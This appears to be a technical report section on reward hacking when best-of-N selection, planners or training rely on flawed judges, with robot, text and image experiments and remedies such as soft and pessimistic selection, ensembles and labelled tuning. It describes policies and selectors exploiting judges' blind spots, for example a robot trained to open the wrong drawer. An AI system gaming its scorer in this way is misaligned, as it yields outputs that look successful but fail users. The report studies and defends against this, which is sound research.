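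The result is more convincing for tasks in which a robot arm that responds too strongly works near a human. When Khattar and colleagues used 18 episodes per task, safe completion on these tasks fell from 77% to 64%. With the correct simulator, it stayed above 80%. The decline for obstacle avoidance was weaker in this larger set.

The average predicted score also fell between 30 and 75 candidates in both of those declines, so neither is a textbook case of reward hacking. Placing a frying pan with noisy positions fits the definition better. Going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, but the correct score of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, though it always did with the correct simulator. The correct score was already close to zero with five candidates, so even here there was no early gain to lose.

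### Unsafe actions that the verifier predicted to be safe

A verifier can select an unsafe action for two reasons. It may predict the violation but give the action so much credit for progress that the action still scores highest. This is a fault in how the score weights progress against violations, and it can happen even with a perfect simulator. The verifier may also fail to predict the violation.

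To isolate the missed violations, Khattar and colleagues went back to saved decisions from 40 of the tasks, where the robot had used noisy positions and 75 candidates. They applied a stricter rule that first removed every candidate with a predicted violation, then picked the remaining candidate with the most predicted progress. This rule chose an unsafe action 95 times when given only the first 5 candidates at each decision, and 161 times when given all 75.

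This comparison is flawed because the count for 5 candidates leaves out 268 decisions where the rule found no action that looked safe. With 75 candidates, the rule always found one. If about a quarter of its choices at those 268 decisions were unsafe, they would account for the whole increase of 66. The robot would still have taken more unsafe actions, but the increase would come from acting where it would otherwise have stopped.

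The results for the other two errors don't have this problem. For these, Khattar and colleagues counted missed violations among the actions the robot actually took, and the number of decisions barely changed with the size of the pool. As the pool grew, the count rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong, so larger pools did lead the robot to take more unsafe actions that looked safe.

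A stricter safety filter wouldn't have prevented these choices. If the winning action has no predicted violation, it already has the most predicted progress of all the candidates that look safe, so it would still win under a stricter filter. Only better information about the action could rule it out.

### Two remedies with mixed results

With 75 candidates, Khattar and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harm. One was soft best-of-N, which draws a candidate at random, with a setting called β controlling how strongly the draw favours high scores. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a very large β amounts to ordinary best-of-N.

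| Error | Ordinary best-of-N: safe completion, violations | Soft best-of-N: safe completion, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% (β = 2) |
| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% (β = 16) |
| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% (β = 8) |

These gains are modest and probably overstated. Khattar and colleagues tried four values of β on the same tasks, and the table shows a favourable value for each verifier error. Someone using a real robot wouldn't know which error the verifier had, and no single β was best for both measures under every error.

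Two of the soft results are better than the 49.8% achieved with the correct simulator. Luck may explain part of this, since each figure comes from only 600 episodes. Another possible reason is that the correct simulator predicts only five steps exactly. The action that looks best over five steps can still leave the robot badly placed for the rest of the task, so the "correct" score is also a proxy for what the user wants.

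The other remedy changed the weights on safety and progress. For each kind of error, Khattar and colleagues fitted the weights that gave the highest correct scores on saved decisions. On the hardest tasks near a human, with an arm that responds too strongly, the fitted weights led to safe completion in 43 of 50 episodes at N = 75, compared with 34 for soft selection with equal weights.

The new weights didn't work in general. On the 57 tasks left out of the fitting, they raised safe completion from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm was too strong but lowered it from 54.2% to 48.8% when the arm was too weak. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, presumably because the noise made the predicted violations too unreliable to use. Safe completion then rose by about 2 points, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%, even though these tasks had been used in the fitting.

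### Critics that learn from preferences

Outside a simulator, developers rarely have exact physics for scoring a robot's actions, so they often train a scorer instead. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and finds that those that need fewer resources and less time to run generally give less trustworthy verdicts. Learned critics need few resources to run, but their verdicts depend on how well they generalise beyond their training data.

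Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested best-of-N with such a critic on two simulated tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate. They made the candidates by adding noise to an action proposed by a policy that imitates demonstrations. The critic was trained on pairs of recordings labelled by a program, and it took object positions as input instead of camera images.

With 500 labelled pairs, selection lowered the scores. A single noisy action at each step earned an average of 755 points on the drawer and 878 on the plate, while using the critic to choose among N = 16 candidates earned 530 and 375. With 2,000 pairs, the same method beat a single noisy action at every N. A perfect critic raised the totals to 898 and 1,111, the same as the policy earned without added noise, so on these tasks selection could at best undo the noise that created the candidates.

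The main experiments used a planner that simulates 256 action sequences at each step and gives more weight to those with higher predicted rewards. At its most selective setting, it comes close to best-of-256. The planner did worst with a critic trained on 300 pairs that one of the researchers had labelled by eye. It opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, although the imitation policy opened it every time without search.

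That critic was the most accurate they trained, at 97% on held-out pairs. The labeller could not tell 55 of the 300 pairs apart, and further tests suggest that the planner needed exactly those close pairs ranked. Accuracy on clear cases is weak evidence that a critic can guide a search that has to choose between near-equals.

Bakshi and Bose also tested one critic that used camera images. It was a small network, far simpler than a vision-language model, trained on the same 500 drawer pairs as the position-based critic. The two critics had nearly the same held-out accuracy, 87% and 88%. Under the most selective search, the drawer opened in 1 of 10 runs with the camera-based critic and in 11 of 20 with the position-based one. The samples are small, but this is another example of judges with nearly equal test scores selecting differently.

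Training data from the planner's own attempts helped most. When these attempts supplied half of the 500 pairs, the drawer opened in 8 of 10 runs, and the average total rose from 504 to 834.

### Visual critics and the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied large visual critics, which are the most similar to the judges discussed elsewhere in this report. One of them, Robometer, takes an instruction and eight frames of a robot's attempt to follow it, and estimates the chance that the attempt succeeded. Luo and colleagues used Robometer to train a robot policy to open the middle drawer, rather than to select among outputs, but the critic's errors matter for both uses.

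Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. It also raised the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the simulator's own record of success provided the reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points. Training with RoboReward-8B, another visual critic, raised wrong-drawer failures by an amount similar to Robometer's.

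The effect carried over to a real robot arm in 120 trials per training reward. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the true reward and 8.3% before either kind of training.

A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady progress. The usual test of the critic also hid the problem, because most failures were attempts that hardly moved anything, which are easy to score low. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

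The same critic would often select wrong-drawer failures in best-of-N. Suppose a program picks the highest-scoring of eight finished attempts from the original policy, and the critic gives successes and wrong-drawer failures equal scores, always above other failures. About 95% of pools would contain at least one success or wrong-drawer failure. The chosen attempt would be a success 52% of the time, up from 17%, and a wrong-drawer failure 43% of the time, up from 14%. Adding more candidates couldn't raise the success rate above 55%.

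If the critic ranks wrong-drawer failures higher than successes, a larger pool would eventually lower the success rate as well. Luo and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a program to choose among 24 fixed noise patterns, each of which makes the policy behave differently. In two runs with Robometer, the program settled on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and the success rate fell.

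They found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place in the simulator, rendered the frames again, and had Robometer score the new frames. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looked as if the robot had achieved nothing. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, close to the results with the true reward. On the real arm, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. The method needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't correct scores for ordinary video of a real robot.

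## Ways to limit the damage and to check for it

Resetting objects before the judge scores an attempt works only in a simulator. Most other remedies change how the program uses the judge's scores, not the judge itself. Researchers have tested these remedies mainly on text.

| Remedy | What it changes | Where researchers tested selection with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned pool size | How many candidates compete | Text, code and software agents |
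| Soft best-of-N | How strongly the score decides the winner | Text and robot actions |
| Pessimistic selection | How much an unusual or uncertain candidate can gain from a high score | Text only |
| Judge ensemble | How many judges contribute to the score | Text and generated images |
| Fitted weights | How much each part of the score counts | Text and robot actions |
| Scoring the pool together | What the judge reads before it scores a candidate | Text, and images in one judge's tests |

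The robot tests used a physics simulator as the verifier, and the image ensembles combined small specialised scorers. Most of these remedies are therefore supported only by analogy when the judge is a vision-language model.

### Choosing the pool size from labelled examples

If quality rises and then falls as candidates are added, the obvious remedy is to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues find it with a method called HedgeTune, which needs a set of outputs with both a judge's score and a true score. With q(u) again standing for the true quality at place u in the judge's ranking, it looks for the N at which expected true quality stops changing:

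∫₀¹ q(u) × (1 + N ln u) × uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0.

In the blind-spot example, q(u) is 1 for u between 0.595 and 0.995, where the answers are correct, and 0 elsewhere. The equation gives N = 9.02, which rounds to the peak found earlier.

This works only if the labelled set contains the judge's rare mistakes. A random sample of 100 answers has a 61% chance of containing no fluent misreading, and the method would then select the largest pool on offer. A random sample needs about 600 answers to have a 95% chance of including one. Labelling the winners of large pools requires far fewer labels. A pool of 128 has a 47% chance of containing a misreading, which the judge always picks, so the winners of five such pools have a 96% chance of including at least one.

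HedgeTune also assumes that quality changes direction at most once, which isn't always true, as the counterexample to Khalaf and colleagues' theorem showed. It sets one N for all prompts, although the best N can differ between them. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger but slower judge could supply the "true" scores, but the tuning would then miss any mistake that both judges make.

Iyengar offers a broader planner called SPLIT. It uses a labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task, to estimate how hard the tasks are and how often the verifier errs. It then chooses the generators, the number of samples, and the number of verifier calls or the acceptance threshold. On unseen text, code and software-agent tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. SPLIT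 only has to rank the options correctly, so an error that affects all of them equally does no harm. For picking the top score, its forecasts were no better than fitting a simple curve.

Taking a majority verdict over more verifier calls raises the ceiling only if it lowers the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate. Suppose 40% of candidates are correct. If the extra calls raise the true positive rate from 90% to 95% but also raise the false positive rate from 50% to 60%, the ceiling falls from 55% to 51%.

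Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which picks the size of the pool at random. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs ordinary best-of-N with that many candidates. The method's KL divergence from the generator is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for a given average score, measured by rank. Also, μ can take any positive value, whereas N must be a whole number. But the method doesn't distinguish overrated candidates from good ones. In the blind-spot example, the best μ is 9.7, which means 10.7 candidates on average. Accuracy is then 93.6%, slightly below the 94.7% from a fixed pool of nine.

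### Soft best-of-N

Ordinary best-of-N gives the whole decision to the top score, even when the runner-up is almost level. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces the random draw that Khattar and colleagues tried on robots. If candidate i has score rᵢ, the chance of choosing it is

exp(β rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β rⱼ).

A larger β means stronger selection. (The original paper divides by its setting λ instead of multiplying, so a small λ there means strong selection.)

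In the bar-chart example, the fluent misreading scored 0.83, a correct answer scored 0.78, and an answer that used the wrong year scored 0.40.

| β | Fluent misreading | Correct answer | Wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 52.8% | 41.1% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 61.7% | 37.4% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Best-of-N | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A moderate β removes most of the plainly bad answer's chance of being selected without making the misreading certain to be selected. The correct answer can't reach a 50% chance here because the misreading is always more likely to be selected.

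Soft selection works partly like a vote, so it does better when many candidates are good. In the full pool of eight, with the scores of the five correct answers spaced evenly from 0.70 to 0.78, soft selection with β = 10 returns a correct answer 67% of the time. A majority vote would be right every time in this pool, so soft selection is more useful for captions, images and robot actions, where candidates rarely match exactly.

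Khalaf and colleagues show that at the best β, the judge's ranking and true quality are uncorrelated among the outputs that selection returns. If the correlation is still positive, a higher β would help, and if it is negative, β is already too high. Checking this requires labelled outputs, as does tuning N.

The right β also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so a value tuned for one judge doesn't carry over to another. To correct for this, Khattar and colleagues divided the scores by their typical spread among candidates for the same decision. The softest setting they tried, β = 0.5, lost most of the benefit.

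In Khalaf and colleagues' text experiment with planted errors, the judge misranked only the top 5% of responses. Soft selection with a well-chosen β gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N when there were roughly 50 or more candidates. They chose β using the true scores, so this is close to the most that soft selection could gain there.

### Pessimistic selection

Soft best-of-N gives each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its score, so it has trouble when the judge overrates a bad answer by a wide margin. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies the distribution that soft best-of-N approaches as the pool of answers grows, and shows that the loss from using a flawed judge can grow exponentially with the size of the judge's errors.

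Huang and colleagues use weights that grow only in a straight line. Their algorithm has a cutoff and a caution setting, called γ here, and gives each output the weight

max(0, (score − cutoff) / γ).

The weight is the number of times more likely the output should become. The program does the following:

1. It samples N outputs and sets the cutoff so that their weights average 1.
2. It samples a second batch and goes through it in order, accepting each output with a probability proportional to its weight.
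3. It returns the first output it accepts, or one extra unselected draw if it accepts none.

When scores are between 0 and 1, the weight can't exceed 1 + 1/γ, no matter how many candidates the program samples. For best-of-N, the limit is N, the number of candidates.

The next table shows the results of the three methods on the blind-spot example. Misreadings score 1, plainly wrong answers score 0, and correct answers' scores vary. Each method uses its best setting, and the soft and pessimistic methods select from an unlimited pool.

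| Score of correct answers | Best-of-N (N = 9) | Soft best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 1 | 94.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 0.8 | 94.7% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 94.7% | 78.6% | 97.6% |

In the last row, pessimistic selection gives a misreading twice the weight of a correct answer, while soft selection gives it 11 times the weight. The example makes the pessimistic method look better than it is, because all plainly wrong answers have the same score and one cutoff removes them all, whereas real scores overlap.

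Huang and colleagues prove that, with the best γ, the shortfall from an ideal system is at most about √C × ε, where C is the coverage number and ε is the judge's typical error. Accuracy may still fall as N grows, but not below the level this bound guarantees. No method can guarantee a shortfall of less than a quarter of √C × ε on every problem. The best γ depends on C and ε, which the user rarely knows, so this method needs tuning too.

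On GSM8K, with OASST as the judge, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the pessimistic method maintained its accuracy. Yu and colleagues object that the pessimistic method is too cautious in practice and, for most combinations of generator and judge, struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

Their own remedy lowers the scores of unfamiliar candidates one at a time. They train a small network on the generator's ordinary answers to predict the judge's internal features, the numbers that one of its middle layers produces. The network predicts these poorly for unusual answers, so its squared error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The program then picks the answer with the highest

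judge's score − λ × prediction error.

The training needs prompts but no correct answers. Yu and colleagues trained only on GSM8K prompts, so the other two benchmarks below also test the method on unfamiliar questions. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Benchmark | Judge alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
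| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty clearly prevented most of the damage. On the two harder benchmarks, however, the best policy was to ignore the judge and pick the most familiar answer, so these results reflect the judge's poor quality as much as the penalty's effectiveness.

Formatting may explain part of the gain. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the judge's top choice out of 1,000 is a wordy, wrong answer that ignores the required format. The penalty drops it to 996th place. An answer in the usual format is both more familiar and easier for an automatic grader to mark as correct. Grading the answers again regardless of format would separate the two effects.

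The network must not predict the judge's features too accurately. Larger versions predicted them better but gave lower final accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%) than small ones (81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a better predictor is also accurate on unusual answers, so it no longer detects them.

Penalising unfamiliar answers does little to prevent a mistake that the generator makes often. If training against the judge has made fluent misreadings common, a network trained on that generator's answers will rate them as familiar. The penalty also counts against correct but unusual answers, which the judge has to find when most of the pool is wrong. If the judge's features mostly reflect the text, an answer that misreads a chart or photograph in ordinary prose will also look familiar, though this has not been tested.

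*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest visual test. It studies noise optimisation, which repeatedly adjusts an image generator's starting noise to raise a score. Unlike best-of-N, this can reach images that the generator would almost never make by chance. Given a prompt for a fly, an existing method that optimised for looks produced an attractive picture with no fly in it. The same method produced almost black images when it optimised for darkness.

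Zhai and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the images the generator would normally make. Limiting how much the noise changes isn't enough, because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different image. In direct comparisons, people preferred images made with the penalty to the existing method's 80.3% of the time. Zhai and colleagues regard best-of-N as less prone to hacking, so the same penalty would probably help less there.

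### Ensembles and other sources of evidence

Averaging several judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. In the earlier bell-curve example, selecting from eight candidates gained 1.01 standard deviations in quality when the judge's error varied as much as quality did. Averaging four such judges with independent errors raises the gain to 1.27, and adding more brings it closer to the oracle's 1.42. If all the judges share half of their error variance, the gain cannot exceed 1.16, however many are averaged.

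Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, for the distribution that soft selection approaches, a growing ensemble of judges comes to perform as well as the true reward if the judges' errors average out to zero. The ensemble converges on any bias the judges share. In the blind-spot example, the average of a hundred judges that all overrate fluent misreadings would still overrate them.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models on text, both for training and for choosing among finished outputs. Ensembles beat single reward models, and they worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Some kinds of reward hacking survived because every member made similar errors. For visual judges, the natural equivalent would be to combine models from different families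 with different training pairs, since models that share an image encoder or dataset can easily share blind spots.

A plain average also doesn't account for some scores being more useful than others. In one case, adding a scorer for looks made images follow their prompts less well. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) fits a weight for each score. It samples candidates for calibration prompts with known true rewards, starts every weight at 1, and adjusts the weights step by step to raise the true reward of the selected outputs. One of the scores is the generator's own log-probability, so the fitted weights can also favour or penalise unusual outputs. Fitting weights can't correct a mistake that all the scores share. When Khattar and colleagues tried the idea on robots, it improved results with one verifier error but worsened them with another.

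A judge can also use the other candidates in the pool as evidence. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a small verifier that reads the generator's internal states for all the answers at once, along with the share of candidates that agree with each answer. On hard maths problems, it improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong alternatives. The winning score also remained a fairly accurate estimate of the chance that the answer was right, which would let a program decline to answer when even the best candidate looks doubtful. The tests used a text model with 1.5 billion parameters. The closest visual counterpart is the judge that Yang and colleagues built to read all its candidates together, though they did not design it to resist reward hacking.

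### Testing whether a gain survives

All these remedies, and any check that they worked, need some measure of true quality. A useful test starts with a large pool of candidates for each prompt, say 128, all scored by the judge. The tester then plots the average judge score and the average true quality of the *same selected outputs* against N, the number of candidates the judge chooses from. Khattar and colleagues did this for robot actions. Reward hacking appears as a range of N where the average judge score rises but the average true quality does not.

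There is no need to draw a new pool for each N. If a pool of M candidates has no tied scores, the candidate in place i from the bottom wins this share of all possible smaller pools of size N:

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four candidates and N = 2, the shares from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Weighting true quality by these shares uses the whole pool and gives a smoother curve than taking just the first N candidates.

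The same plot should include random choice, the oracle and, where answers can match, majority vote, all computed from the same pools. Without random choice, the effect of a change in sampling settings can be mistaken for an effect of the judge. Averages should be reported with a count of the most serious failures, since wrong-drawer errors or safety violations can increase even as the success rate rises.

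Next, the tester keeps the judge and replaces the generator with one from a family that did not supply the judge's training data. Raw accuracy also depends on the quality of the new pool, so the share of the gap between random choice and the oracle that the judge closes is a fairer comparison. Suppose random choice scores 50%, the judge 62% and the oracle 80% with the familiar generator, and 60%, 65% and 85% with the new one. The judge's accuracy rises, but the share of the gap it closes falls from 40% to 20%.

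A tester can check a judge for particular blind spots by planting candidates altered to exploit them. The tester might rewrite a wrong answer to a chart question as a confident explanation without changing its number, or write the prompt across a poor picture. The tester then puts each altered candidate into a pool in place of its original, shuffles the pool, and compares how often the two versions win. People should check that the edit didn't improve the candidate.

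How much a high win rate matters depends on where the candidates come from. If the altered version wins 60% of the pools that contain it, but the generator produces such outputs only once in 1,000 draws, it would win about 1% of all pools of 16. If outside contributors can submit it to every pool, it could win 60% of all pools.

Finally, the measure of true quality must be independent of the judge, which rules out models trained on the same preferences and the tool that labelled the judge's training pairs. For captions and pictures, this usually means having people assess at least a sample of the selected outputs. The final test should also exclude prompts used to tune N, β or γ.

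### How many labels a reliable curve needs

The highest point on a plotted curve may be a lucky fluctuation, so it may not show the best N. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) works out what it takes to draw a band that contains the true accuracy at every pool size at once, with 95% confidence.

They tested their method on 100 text-only exam questions from MMLU-Pro, with pools of up to 64 answers from GPT-6 Luna. Each answer's score was the model's own average log-probability per token. They needed an average of 79,133 generated answers and 6,160 correctness labels to estimate the whole curve to within 3.1 percentage points. A standard design with a fixed sample size would have needed 192,000 answers.

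A few labels are enough because only answers that win at some pool size need one. As a program goes through a pool in random order, an answer wins at some size only if it beats all the earlier ones. The tenth answer, for example, has a one-in-ten chance of doing so. In a pool of 64, this happens on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64 times, or about 4.7.

Many of the 6,160 labels were for repeated answers to multiple-choice questions, so only 256 different answers had to be graded. Captions and images rarely repeat, so nearly every one would need its own label. If a person took a minute to mark each as acceptable or not, 6,160 labels would take about 100 hours.

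Selecting answers by this score raised accuracy only slightly, from 73.6% with one answer to 76.7% with 64. Majority vote reached 78.7%. The oracle reached 96.0%, so selection closed about a seventh of the gap between one answer and the oracle.

Sarkar and Baichoo also studied 217 stored combinations of text generators, benchmarks and scorers. None had fallen more than 3.1 points below its own best accuracy by N = 64. Among the 185 held out for testing, the typical accuracy curve came within 3.1 points of its best by N = 10. But the main set had only 100 stored answers per question, so very rare overrated answers would often be missing from it.

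An answer that appears once in thousands of draws can still change accuracy at the largest pool sizes if the judge selects it whenever it appears. To rule out such answers with any method, the number of generated answers must grow at least in proportion to the largest pool size.

The band also applies only to the 100 questions tested. Sarkar and Baichoo's simple bound can extend it to new questions of the same kind, but this adds about 20 points on each side and lowers the overall confidence to 90%. Reducing that extra margin to 3.1 points would take about 4,000 questions.

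It takes fewer labels to answer a narrower question, such as whether selecting from 64 candidates gives worse results than selecting from 8. If the larger pool changes whether the selected answer is correct on 15% of questions, then by a standard calculation a developer would need about 1,300 questions, with two labels each, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. A test on 200 questions, the size of many published comparisons, would usually miss a drop that small.
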